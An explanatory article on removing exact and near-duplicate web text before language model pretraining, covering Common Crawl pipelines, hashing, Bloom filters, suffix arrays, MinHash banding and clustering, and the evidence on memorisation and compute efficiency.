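# Removing duplicate and redundant web text before pretraining, and its effect on how efficiently language models learn

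## Web corpora, training budgets and the meaning of learning efficiency

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long process in which a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the next piece of a text well. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007 and offers its archive for free. The same text appears many times in the archive, and deduplication removes the extra copies before training. Data pruning is the broader practice of removing any document that adds little, either because it repeats another or because it is of poor quality. Developers do both hoping that a model will learn more from the same amount of computation. Whether it does depends on how one defines efficiency and on whether text or computation is scarcer.

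### From snapshot to training text

Common Crawl publishes its archive in snapshots, each covering a few weeks of fetching. The latest holds 2.20 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content, fetched from 6 to 19 November (Common Crawl, *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The crawler, a program that requests pages and stores the replies, works through a list of addresses. Common Crawl derives each month's list from the previous crawl's database and ranks the entries by how closely links connect a site to the rest of the web (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, 2026).

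Crawled pages arrive as HTML, code that includes menus, scripts and adverts, and a program has to extract the readable text. Common Crawl offers its own extracted text (the WET files) alongside the raw pages (the WARC files), and many early corpora were built from the WET files because this avoided running a separate extractor. *FineWeb*, a report by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, compares the WET text with text extracted from the raw pages, using one snapshot from 2019. The WET files yielded about 254 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The extraction library trafilatura yielded about 200 billion from the same pages, and the model trained on this smaller corpus performed much better. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found the same with models of 1.4 billion parameters. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model trained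 on WET text scored 20.7, while those trained on text from two stricter extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5. A site's menu recurs on every one of its pages, so good extraction removes a fair amount of repetition before deduplication begins.

The usual filters come next. A small classifier guesses the language and drops pages in the wrong one, a blocklist drops spam and adult sites, and simple rules drop pages with too few words, too many symbols or too many repeated lines. Deduplication comes before, between or after these filters, depending on the project. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, put the removal of exact duplicates early and published the count at each step, for English text from the snapshots of 2013 to 2024:

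| Step in CuraWeb | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 184.9 |
| One copy kept of each exact duplicate | 41.4 |
| Blocklist of sites | 39.1 |
| Rule-based filters | 34.2 |
| Quality filter based on a trained model | 23.2 |

Near-duplicates and semantic duplicates were removed next. Exact copies alone account for more than three quarters of the starting documents, with about four and a half copies of each text on average. Conventional thresholds, which throw out many pages of mathematics and code, would have left 12.7 billion documents after the rule-based step instead of 34.2 billion. For FineWeb, Hugging Face filtered first and removed copies afterwards. The 96 snapshots shrank to 36 trillion tokens after the first filters, 20 trillion after deduplication within each snapshot, and 15 trillion after a further set of rules.

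These figures come from open projects. The leading laboratories seldom disclose their pipelines, and public documents do not show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google remove duplicates today. Openly downloadable models are often no better documented. *DataComp-LM* noted in 2024 that details of training sets were becoming rarer even for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and *Institutional Books* (2026) adds GLM and Kimi to the list of those that reveal little. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the cost of experiments, which few organisations can afford, and add that many of those that can do not share what they learn. Some recent reports do give details, however. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) outlines a three-stage deduplication process, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a Common Crawl pipeline behind a training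 run of 20.7 trillion tokens. But describing a pipeline does not show how well it works, and the controlled comparisons come mostly from models under 10 billion parameters. Within that range, small trials predict the results of larger ones fairly well. In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues scored ten ways of building a corpus at several model sizes, and the scores at 1.4 billion parameters correlated at 0.92 with those at 6.9 billion.

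### Why the same text recurs

Some of the duplication comes from the crawler revisiting pages. Of the 2.20 billion pages in the November 2026 snapshot, 767.9 million came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, so about two thirds were return visits. Paris and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the snapshots from 2020 to 2025 and estimated that about 40 per cent of the domains within the crawler's reach form a persistent core that it visits every time.

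When a crawler revisits a page, it rarely gets a file that is identical byte for byte. Common Crawl's statistics put the overlap in raw content between snapshots at around 1 per cent, which is within the estimate's margin of error. Often the raw pages differ only in a time stamp or a list of recent articles, and text extraction removes much of that material. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) cites a study that fetched 55,000 addresses repeatedly over five weeks and found that two thirds of the pages changed, most of them minimally. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports that 785.8 million texts were extracted from the HTML pages in an archive of the German academic web, built from 26 crawls over several years. Of these texts, 111.3 million, or about one in seven, were distinct.

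Copies also arise within a single snapshot. Thompson (2017), in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, a mailing-list exchange with the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel, asked why the April 2014 snapshot held 2.64 billion captures of only 1.72 billion addresses. Nagel attributed the repeats to redirects. Many sites send visitors from an old page to the home page or a login page instead of reporting that the old page is gone, and the crawler stores the destination again. Another participant found that 30 per cent of the distinct addresses in a sample differed only in their query parameters, the part after the question mark, which often doesn't change what the page displays. Common Crawl has since cleaned up much of this duplication, and by 2017 Nagel put repeated captures of one address at 1 to 2 per cent.

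The rest of the repetition comes from the web itself. Mirror sites and aggregators republish other people's pages. News agencies distribute one story to many outlets, which then shorten or edit it, so the copies differ in length and wording (*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, 2022). In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) classed 13.6 per cent of the documents in the RealNews news corpus as near-duplicates, many of them the same article published on several sites.

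Templates produce the largest groups of duplicates. In C4, a widely used corpus built from a single 2019 snapshot of the web, Lee and colleagues found travel pages that advertised the same holiday flights with only the airports, months and countries changed. One cluster of near-duplicates had 250,933 members, and one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times. CuraWeb's developers found the same pattern in tax and salary calculators with a page for every jurisdiction. The AI company Zyphra examined the duplicate clusters in several open corpora and found that the big ones contained mostly poor material, such as repeated adverts and the standard text of licence agreements. Deduplication programs don't distinguish between a flight advert that a script generated 50,000 times and a wire story that fifty newspapers chose to print.

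### Loss, compute and the basic scaling law

Researchers measure how well a language model has learned by computing its cross-entropy loss L on held-out text, which they have kept out of training. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This negative logarithm is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one hundredth, so a lower loss means better predictions.

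Perplexity and bits per byte express the same loss in different units. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A loss of 2.5 is a perplexity of about 12, meaning the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is lower on program code than on web prose because code is more predictable. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.2 on code and 49.7 on C4 for a single training mixture. Bits per byte is the total loss on a text, converted from natural logarithms to base 2 and divided by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens. If tokens average 4.5 bytes, a loss of 2.5 is 0.80 bits per byte. Bits per byte lets researchers compare models that split text into tokens differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open family of models, uses it to score small trial runs.

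The size of a training run depends on two numbers. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of training tokens, repeats included. Each token costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so the total compute is

C = 6ND

A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens therefore needs about 5.7 × 10^21 operations.

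Loss falls with both numbers in a regular way. The usual formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of text. A, B, a and b are found by fitting the formula to many runs. For a fixed C, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, so some combination of N and D minimizes the loss. The exponents a and b are close to each other, so as compute increases, N and D should grow at about the same rate. In practice the optimum is near 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the example above. At the optimum, the two penalties combine to give L = E + K/C^g, with g = ab/(a + b).

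The formula assumes that every token is new. It has no term for a document that the model has already processed ninety times, and most of the research on duplicates amounts to measuring how training on such a document again affects the model.

### Three meanings of efficiency

Learning more efficiently can mean reaching the same loss with less compute, reaching the same loss with fewer unique tokens, or reaching a lower loss with the same compute. The first matters for the cost of training, and the second matters where text is scarce. Most experiments measure the third because it is the easiest to control. Hugging Face, for instance, trained pairs of identical 1.8-billion-parameter models on equal numbers of tokens from two versions of a corpus and compared their scores. A saving in one sense need not be a saving in another. For example, four epochs (full passes) over 25 billion tokens use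 as much compute as one pass over 100 billion, but only a quarter of the text.

Compute-equivalent gain translates a difference in loss at equal compute into a ratio of compute, which is easier to interpret. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the compute that a reference run without repetition would need to reach the observed loss, divided by the compute spent. A gain of 1 means no difference, and a gain below 1 means some of the compute was wasted.

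Suppose that the reducible loss, L − E, falls with compute C as C^-0.3, and that duplicates make a run's L − E 10 per cent higher than the reference run's. The reference run would reach that higher loss with a fraction x of the compute, where x^-0.3 = 1.1, so x is 1.1^(-1/0.3), or about 0.73. This fraction is the gain, and it means that about 27 per cent of the compute was wasted.

This effect would barely show in the raw loss. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a loss floor of E = 2.365 and an exponent of 0.317 to six small models trained without repetition. Their curve predicts a loss of about 2.93 for the largest, which has 344 million parameters. Only 0.56 of that is above the floor, so raising L − E by 10 per cent raises the total loss by less than 2 per cent. For the same reason, the conversion from loss to gain is sensitive to small errors. An error of 1 per cent in L − E changes the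 gain by about 3 per cent, and E is itself an estimate from six runs. The gain also depends on the exponent, and with an exponent of 0.15 the same 10 per cent increase would have meant a gain of 0.53. Gains from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

A gain at one budget may also not last at a larger one. Wang and colleagues distinguish acceleration, where a better choice of data reaches a given performance with fewer examples, from advancement, where it improves the best performance attainable with unlimited data. They prove, for an idealised learner, that advancement requires a mismatch between the uncurated training text and the text on which one tests the model. Where the two already match, choosing the data better can only speed learning up, and in their experiments with language models such gains tended to shrink as training went on. For deduplication this makes the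 choice of test text important. Raw web pages as a test set contain the same flight adverts as the raw corpus, and a model trained without the adverts will predict them worse. On encyclopaedia articles or exam questions the raw corpus is the one that fits badly. (Whether pruning can go further and change the exponent of the scaling law is a separate dispute.)

### Scarce compute and scarce text

The benefit of removing a document also depends on what takes its place. In Li and colleagues' DataComp-LM benchmark, a participant training the 6.9-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter chooses 138 billion tokens from a pool of 7.85 trillion. The run is compute-limited, because its budget covers less than 2 per cent of the available text. Every duplicate removed makes room for a document that the model would otherwise never have processed, so pruning has no drawback beyond the work it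 takes.

In the data-limited situation, the developer has more compute than is needed to train on all the fresh text once. Discarding a document then means either shortening the run or repeating some of the remaining text. Removing a near-duplicate that differs in a few useful sentences therefore loses those sentences without making room for fresh text.

Chudnovsky and colleagues hold that frontier pretraining is already data-limited. For open corpora, this depends on how long a model is trained and how heavily the text is filtered. At 20 tokens per parameter, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would be enough to train a 750-billion-parameter model in one pass. But developers now train far beyond that ratio, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run than a large one. The 7-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3* was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, about 850 per parameter. Pruning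 also reduces the supply. FineWeb-Edu, the subset of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, enough at 20 per parameter for a model of only 65 billion parameters. Filtering that heavily can leave a developer with too little text, even when the original corpus exceeded the training budget.

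## Exact copies and near-copies: how they are defined and found

A program that removes duplicates needs a rule for when two texts count as the same. The strictest rule requires texts to match character for character, and it takes little enough computation to run on tens of billions of documents. Looser rules allow small differences, such as a changed date or an added caption. They take more computation, and they sometimes delete pages that a reader would not call copies.

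### Matching whole documents

To find exact duplicates, a program computes a hash of each document, a short number that a fixed procedure derives from the full text. Identical texts always get the same hash, and different texts almost never do. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a system for organising web corpora that first normalises each text by evening out whitespace, unifying alternative encodings of the same character and removing invisible characters. It then computes a 128-bit hash, divides it by the number of storage buckets and files the document under the remainder. Identical texts land in the same bucket, so separate machines can process separate buckets without missing a pair. Within each bucket, the system keeps the first document with a given hash and drops the rest. The chance that any two of 38.7 billion distinct documents share a 128-bit hash is about 2 in 10^18, which is negligible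 in practice.

A single changed character produces a different hash, so the number of copies found depends on whether one hashes the raw files or the text extracted from them. For the PDFs in the German academic archive, *RefinedGAW* first hashed the raw files. This cut 84.9 million captures to 15.0 million distinct files and avoided 69.8 million runs of OCR, the software that turns images of pages into text. Hashing the extracted texts then revealed another 2.4 million copies, from files with different bytes but the same words.

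A program can also compare addresses instead of text. URL matching can discard new text, because a front page keeps its address while its content changes daily, and it can miss duplicates, because one article can sit at many addresses that differ only in a tracking parameter. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus of 5 trillion tokens for which URL matching was a supplementary step. The corpus was too large to deduplicate in one job, so its developers split it into 100 parts and dropped from each part any address they had already kept from an earlier one. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tried keeping one document per address across all 96 snapshots in Hugging Face's corpus. They had already removed near-duplicates within each snapshot, but the extra step would still have removed 71.5 per cent of the remaining tokens.

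Storing billions of hashes or addresses takes a lot of memory. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, needs much less. It is a long row of bits, all zero at the start. To add an item, the program runs it through k hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets those k bits to one. To check a new item, the program looks up the item's own k positions. If any of them is still zero, the item is certainly new. If all are one, the item is probably a repeat, though other items may have set those bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never lets a true repeat through, but it occasionally causes a program to discard a unique document. With m bits and n stored items, this happens to a new item with probability of about

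(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A Bloom filter with ten bits per item and seven hash functions wrongly flags 0.8 per cent of new items as duplicates. If the corpus doubles but the filter stays the same size, the rate rises to about 14 per cent. Dolma, an open corpus, used Bloom filters on URLs, documents and paragraphs. RealNews, a news corpus, used one on the first 100 characters of each article.

### Repeated passages

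Matching whole documents misses passages such as a licence notice that recurs in a million otherwise different pages. To find such passages, Lee and colleagues used a suffix array. Their program joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts its suffixes, where a suffix is the text from any given position to the end. The suffixes of "banana", in alphabetical order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The array stores only their starting positions, here 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3.

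Sorting brings suffixes with the same beginning together. In the example, "ana" and "anana" are neighbours and share their first three letters, which shows that "ana" occurs twice in "banana". The program goes down the list once, comparing each entry with the next, and finds every repeat above a chosen length without comparing all passages with one another. For C4, which takes up 350 gigabytes, building the suffix array took just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and finding the duplicates took less than an hour more. The array filled 1.5 terabytes.

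The chosen match length matters because short phrases recur in all writing. Lee and colleagues plotted how often a passage of a given length has an exact copy elsewhere in the corpus. Matches under 10 tokens were very common, and the curve bent sharply at about 10. They inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand and found no false positives, then set the threshold at 50 to be safe. Most later projects have used similar or higher thresholds.

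Projects also differ in what they do with a repeated passage. Lee and colleagues remove it from one of two matching documents, *RefinedWeb* cuts every copy, and *Olmo 3* keeps at least one. Because cutting can leave broken sentences, *RefinedWeb* also tested keeping the passages but excluding them from the loss, and dropping whole documents that contained them. Neither alternative made a significant difference to the trained models' scores. Lee and colleagues also note that text crediting a source often recurs across documents, so removing repeated passages may delete the attribution and leave the content.

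### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

For near-duplicates, a program needs a measure of how much two documents overlap. The usual choice starts by breaking each document into shingles, or n-grams, which are all its runs of n consecutive words or tokens. With n = 5, the sentence "the flight leaves Halifax on Monday morning" has three shingles, beginning at "the", "flight" and "leaves". The program treats a document as the set of its shingles and ignores how often or where each occurs. The Jaccard similarity of two documents with shingle sets A and B is

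J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity J of two documents is the number of shingles they have in common divided by the number that occur in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Developers usually call two documents near-duplicates when J is at least 0.75 or 0.8.

Changing one word alters every shingle that contains it, up to five in all. In the sentence above, replacing Halifax with another airport changes all three shingles, and J falls to 0. In a 500-word page without repeated phrases, the versions before and after the same edit share 491 of their 501 distinct shingles, and J is 0.98. One edit therefore lowers J much more in a short text than in a long one. With a smaller n, the same edit lowers J less. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, uses three-word shingles.

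### MinHash and the detection curve

Computing J for every pair of documents is infeasible. *Olmo 3* had 12.8 billion documents left after removing exact duplicates, which makes about 8 × 10^19 pairs. It used MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder introduced in 1997 and that most open corpora now rely on. MinHash replaces each document with a short list of numbers that can be used to estimate J.

A hash function assigns each shingle an effectively random number, and the MinHash of a document is the smallest number among its shingles. Two documents have the same MinHash with probability J. Each shingle in the combined set from both documents is equally likely to have the smallest number. The MinHashes agree only if that shingle occurs in both documents, since otherwise the document containing it has a smaller minimum than the other. The probability of agreement is therefore the fraction of the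 combined set that lies in both documents, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is J. *Topic Discovery in Massive Text Corpora Based on Min-Hashing* (2018) states this result for truly random orderings of the shingles, for which it is exact, and practical hash functions come close.

Comparing one MinHash from each document shows only whether the two values match, so the program uses k different hash functions and keeps the k minima as each document's signature. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates J, with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k). With the 64 hashes used for *SomaliWeb*, the standard error is 0.0625 at J = 0.5.

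Signatures are quick to compare, but there are still far too many pairs. The program avoids most comparisons by cutting each signature into b bands of r values. It files every document under each of its bands and considers only pairs that match on all r values of at least one band. Their chance of meeting follows in three steps:

- The two documents agree on one value with probability J, and on all r values of a given band with probability J^r.
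- They fail to match on that band with probability 1 − J^r, and on all b bands with probability (1 − J^r)^b.
- They match on at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

Penedo and colleagues used 112 hashes in 14 bands of 8. For two documents with J = 0.75, J^8 is 0.100, so a given band fails to match with probability 0.900. All 14 fail with probability 0.900^14, or 0.23, so the program detects the pair 77 per cent of the time. It detects 56 per cent of pairs at J = 0.70 and 92 per cent at J = 0.80. Plotted against J, the probability of detection is an S-shaped curve, close to zero for dissimilar documents and close to one for very similar ones. A developer can choose b and r to set where the curve rises and how steeply. The table applies the formula to the settings of five corpora, including *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918.

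| Corpus | Bands × hashes | J = 0.5 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.8 | J = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 14 × 8 | 5% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| RefinedWeb | 450 × 20 | under 0.1% | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| Olmo 3 | 26 × 11 | 1% | 41% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| SomaliWeb | 16 × 4 | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 8 × 8 | 3% | 38% | 77% | 99% |

RefinedWeb uses 9,000 hashes, as Lee and colleagues did, which gives the sharpest cut-off but requires eighty times as much hashing and storage as FineWeb's 112. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues accepted some uncertainty near the threshold to reduce computation and storage.

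That uncertainty can be considerable, because moderately similar pairs may be far more common than true near-duplicates. Suppose a corpus holds a hundred pairs at J = 0.5 for every pair at 0.9. For each pair at 0.9 that the 14-band setting finds, it will also flag about five at 0.5. *RefinedGAW*'s developers used this setting to compare their German texts with three other German collections, then computed the exact similarity of 53,490 flagged pairs, leaving out exact matches. Depending on the comparison, only 19 to 67 per cent of the pairs reached 0.8.

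A program can check the flagged pairs before deleting anything. *SomaliWeb* computed the exact J of each flagged pair and treated only those at 0.8 or more as duplicates, so its loose bands did not cause it to delete pages that weren't duplicates. Lee and colleagues also required an edit similarity above 0.8. To calculate it, they divided the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other by the length of the longer document, then subtracted the result from 1. The RefinedWeb team did not check flagged pairs because, with all of Common Crawl to draw on, they preferred losing some good pages to keeping duplicates.

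### From matching pairs to clusters

MinHash produces pairs of matching documents. The standard approach to removing duplicates groups documents into clusters, with two documents in the same cluster if a match or a chain of matches connects them. If A matches C and B matches C, all three are in one cluster even if A and B never matched. The program then keeps one document per cluster. FineWeb's pipeline picks it at random, *Olmo 3*'s takes the most recently crawled, and *Wieszcz-XIX*'s takes the longest.

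Chains of matches can join documents that have little in common. Suppose someone edits a 100-word page ten times, changing two more words each time, with the changes spread evenly over the page. Successive versions have a J of about 0.81, so the 14-band setting links each to the next with a probability of about 95 per cent. After five edits, the similarity to the original falls to 0.32. After ten, every fifth word is different, so the first and last versions share no five-word sequence. All eleven versions can still end up in one cluster, and deduplication then removes ten of them.

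On the web, shared boilerplate often links documents into the same cluster. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026), a system built at Zyphra, avoids clusters of this kind because common boilerplate would create enormous ones. *Olmo 3* kept the clusters but checked them afterwards. In any cluster of fewer than 500 documents, it computed the exact similarity of every pair, this time with three-token shingles, and regrouped the documents by the result. Larger clusters would have needed too many comparisons, so it ran MinHash on them again with a much stricter setting of 200 bands of 31 hashes.

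The size of a cluster shows roughly how often a text occurs on the web, but deleting duplicates normally discards this information. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, records the cluster size for each document kept. A developer can then repeat documents from larger clusters during training, which is called rehydration, and cap the repetition for very large clusters, which are usually spam.

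### Templates, quotations and boilerplate

All these definitions are about wording, and they can give odd results where wording and content come apart. Templates are the commonest case. Two pages that differ only in a name are near-duplicates to most readers, but whether MinHash flags them depends on how often the name occurs. A 100-word page has 96 five-word shingles, and each separate one-word difference changes five of them:

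| One-word differences | J | Probability of detection (14 bands of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 38% |

Exact hashing would miss all four. Edit similarity depends less on where the changes fall, but it also has a threshold. Lee and colleagues list C4 pairs that scored almost exactly at the threshold of 0.8, including two adverts for parking near different restaurants. Pairs that were slightly less alike stayed in the corpus. In a few cases, the words that differ are what make a page useful. In their Wikipedia data, the method paired articles on two different television awards because both followed the same layout. Treating them as duplicates means losing one of the articles.

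Whether a method detects a copied news article depends on how much other text surrounds it. One RealNews example is a Reuters story about motorcycles in Southeast Asia that appears on another site with a photo caption in front. The caption changes the first 100 characters, so the corpus's own Bloom filter could not have caught the copy. A 40-word caption on a 500-word story would still leave J at 0.93. If a blogger quotes the whole story within a 1,500-word page, J falls to 0.33, and the 14-band setting detects the pair about once in 500 times. A suffix array finds the quotation easily, but cutting it leaves the blogger's commentary without the text it is about.

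Whether MinHash removes a page that shares boilerplate with another depends on how much of each page is boilerplate. If two 700-word pages share a 120-word legal notice, J is only 0.09. MinHash keeps both pages, and a suffix array can remove the notice. But many shop and directory pages are mostly boilerplate. Two 460-word pages with 400 words in common have a J of 0.77, and the 14-band setting flags them 83 per cent of the time. If it does, the program deletes one of the pages, including 60 words that may occur nowhere else.

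Comparing wording can't find all repeated text. *Wieszcz-XIX* includes works in more than one edition, such as a clean transcription and an OCR scan with old spellings and recognition errors. These editions share few word sequences, so finding them requires comparing meanings through embeddings.

### How much duplication the methods find

Lee and colleagues applied both MinHash and the suffix array to four corpora that researchers were already using:

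| Corpus | Documents flagged as near-duplicates | Tokens in repeated 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word (news sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The two methods overlap a good deal. Of the C4 documents that MinHash removed, 77 per cent also contained a repeated passage of 50 tokens. The One Billion Word corpus is the exception to the general pattern because its documents are single sentences, and 90 per cent of them are too short to contain a 50-token match. Duplication within C4 was very uneven. About 1.8 million clusters contained only two documents, while 280 contained more than 5,000.

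The C4 and RealNews figures understate the duplication in raw web text because the makers of both corpora had already removed some duplicates, and because C4 draws on a single snapshot. *Olmo 3* started from 104 snapshots, filtered them for language and quality to get 38.7 billion documents, and then removed duplicates in three stages.

The first stage compared 128-bit hashes, within each snapshot and then across all of them. It cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents, a reduction of 67 per cent. Next came MinHash, with the checks on clusters described above, which brought the number down to 9.8 billion. MinHash would have found the exact copies too, but hashing finds them at a fraction of the cost. The developers ran MinHash on 32 separate shards of the corpus, so copies in different shards escaped, and the 23 per cent that it removed is a lower bound. (Splitting a corpus in this way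 also affects training, and not always for the worse.)

The last stage used suffix arrays to find repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or somewhat over 100 tokens. Removing only these passages can leave fragments of text between them, so the program removed any stretch of a document that began and ended with repeated passages and was at least 80 per cent covered by them. This stage removed 14 per cent of the text but few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents. Exact hashing, the simplest method, accounted for about nine tenths of all the documents removed.

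Exact matching can remove most of the texts in an archive that revisits the same sites for years. In *RefinedGAW*, hashing alone reduced the web texts to about one in seven, and the developers left near-duplicates in. Only 32 per cent of the distinct texts appeared in more than one of the 26 crawls, but there were also copies within crawls. In 31 per cent of the cases where a text appeared in a crawl, the crawler had stored it more than once.

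Near-duplicates are much rarer in collections of books and papers. *Wieszcz-XIX* removed only 0.225 per cent of its text as near-duplicates, mostly repeated scans of the same book and newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued more than once. *Olmo 3* used MinHash to remove 2.3 per cent of its academic PDFs. For Somali web pages the figure was 10.6 per cent, in clusters that averaged between two and three documents.

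The measured duplication rate also depends on sample size. Penedo and colleagues simulated a 20-trillion-token corpus of 100 identical snapshots, so that every document had 99 copies. Nearly all documents were unique in a random sample of 1 billion tokens, but most occurred several times in a sample of 1 trillion. A developer who checks only a small sample can therefore miss heavy duplication in the full corpus.

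### Corpora that keep growing

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot roughly every month, and comparing each one with everything collected before takes a lot of computation if the program has to rebuild its index every time. Two systems from 2026 instead add new documents to an existing index. *FOLD* (2026) links each document to others with similar signatures in a network. To check a new document, it follows the links towards closer and closer matches, so it examines only a small part of the collection. At 30 million documents, it found 94 to 97 per cent of the duplicates.

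*PUFFER* keeps the ordinary banding rule but stores the index differently. For each band, it keeps sorted lists of past documents' values on disk, looks up new documents by binary search, and periodically merges the lists to keep their number small. With 16 bands, this takes 128 bytes per document. In the same tests, an ordinary in-memory MinHash index took about 6,500 bytes per document and exceeded a 900-gibibyte limit after 174 million documents. Yang and colleagues added a billion documents to *PUFFER*'s index, in 40 batches, in about 1 hour 45 minutes. They used artificial band values, so this time excludes reading the documents and computing their signatures, which any MinHash system has to do. Zyphra has since run the system on more than 30 billion real documents. *PUFFER* can also remove a single dataset from the index, for instance after a licence complaint, without rebuilding the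 rest.

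## The argument for removal: memorisation, test leakage and wasted steps

The usual argument for deduplication runs as follows:

1. Web text holds many copies of the same material.
2. A model memorises text that recurs in its training data and may later reproduce it.
3. A copy teaches the model little that it did not learn from the first instance, so training on it wastes compute.
4. When training and test data share text, test scores come out too high.
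5. Removing copies should therefore give a model that memorises less and learns more per training step, with scores that developers can trust.

The counts from Common Crawl and C4 settle the first point, and the evidence on memorisation is also strong. The evidence on wasted compute is weaker, and the amount wasted depends on how many copies a corpus contains before deduplication.

### Memorisation and the number of copies

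In 2021 Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different version of C4. The first version was the corpus as published, with 177.3 billion tokens. The second left out near-duplicates and was 2 per cent smaller than the original. The third left out repeated 50-token passages and was 7 per cent smaller than the original. Each model made about two passes over its corpus.

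The researchers then had every model generate 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens. In some trials the model had no prompt, and in others it was given the first 32 tokens of a real document. They counted a token as memorised if it was part of a run of at least 50 tokens that appeared verbatim in the training data. The table shows the share of memorised tokens after one epoch.

| Prompt | Published C4 | Near-duplicates removed | Repeated passages removed |
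|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Training document with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training document without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Validation document with duplicates in the training data | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Validation document without duplicates | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

When models generated text without a prompt, deduplication cut verbatim copying by a factor of 10 to 14. Removing near-duplicates made no difference for training documents that had none, so the improvement came from the duplicated text. The gap narrowed after the second epoch. The model trained on the published version of C4 then copied 1.57 per cent of its output, while the two trained on deduplicated versions copied 0.26 and 0.17 per cent, reductions of about sixfold and ninefold. GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, also copied from its own training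 corpus, and more than 5 per cent of the tokens it produced were part of 50-token matches.

How much this copying matters depends on what the model copies. Most of the passages Lee and colleagues found were adverts, including one that C4 contains 5,497 times. They did not try to separate harmful copying, such as repeating a private phone number, from harmless copying, and they note that some tasks require memorisation. A model that answers factual questions without looking anything up must have memorised the facts.

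Naturally duplicated text also differs from other text in more than its copy count. Adverts and templates are easy to predict, and a model might reproduce them partly for that reason. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assigning copy counts at random. They inserted book passages, made-up biographies, benchmark questions and other texts into an already deduplicated corpus, each 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They then trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and trained a matching model for each on the same corpus without the insertions.

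Memorisation rose with the number of copies, and larger models memorised text after fewer copies. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on it, but verbatim reproduction began only at 16. With 16 copies of a biography, someone who already knew most of it could almost always use the model to pick out a missing detail from a list. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text from prompts, Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that memorisation grows with the logarithm of the number of copies. If so, cutting 1,000 copies to 100 reduces memorisation about as much as cutting 10 copies to one.

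Memorisation also depends on the size of the corpus and on when the copies appear in training. When Wei and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the same inserted texts were memorised less, because the copies were a smaller share of the whole. The finished model had forgotten copies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it remembered more than usual when they appeared only in the last quarter. The researchers therefore recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus and placing it early in training, in addition to deduplication. Dilution has a limit with web data, since adding more Common Crawl snapshots also adds more copies.

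The insertions totalled 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and did not lower the models' scores on general benchmarks. A model can therefore memorise private or copyrighted text at a level of duplication far too low to waste a noticeable amount of compute. This is one reason to treat memorisation and efficiency as separate arguments for removing duplicates.

### Near-copies that escape removal

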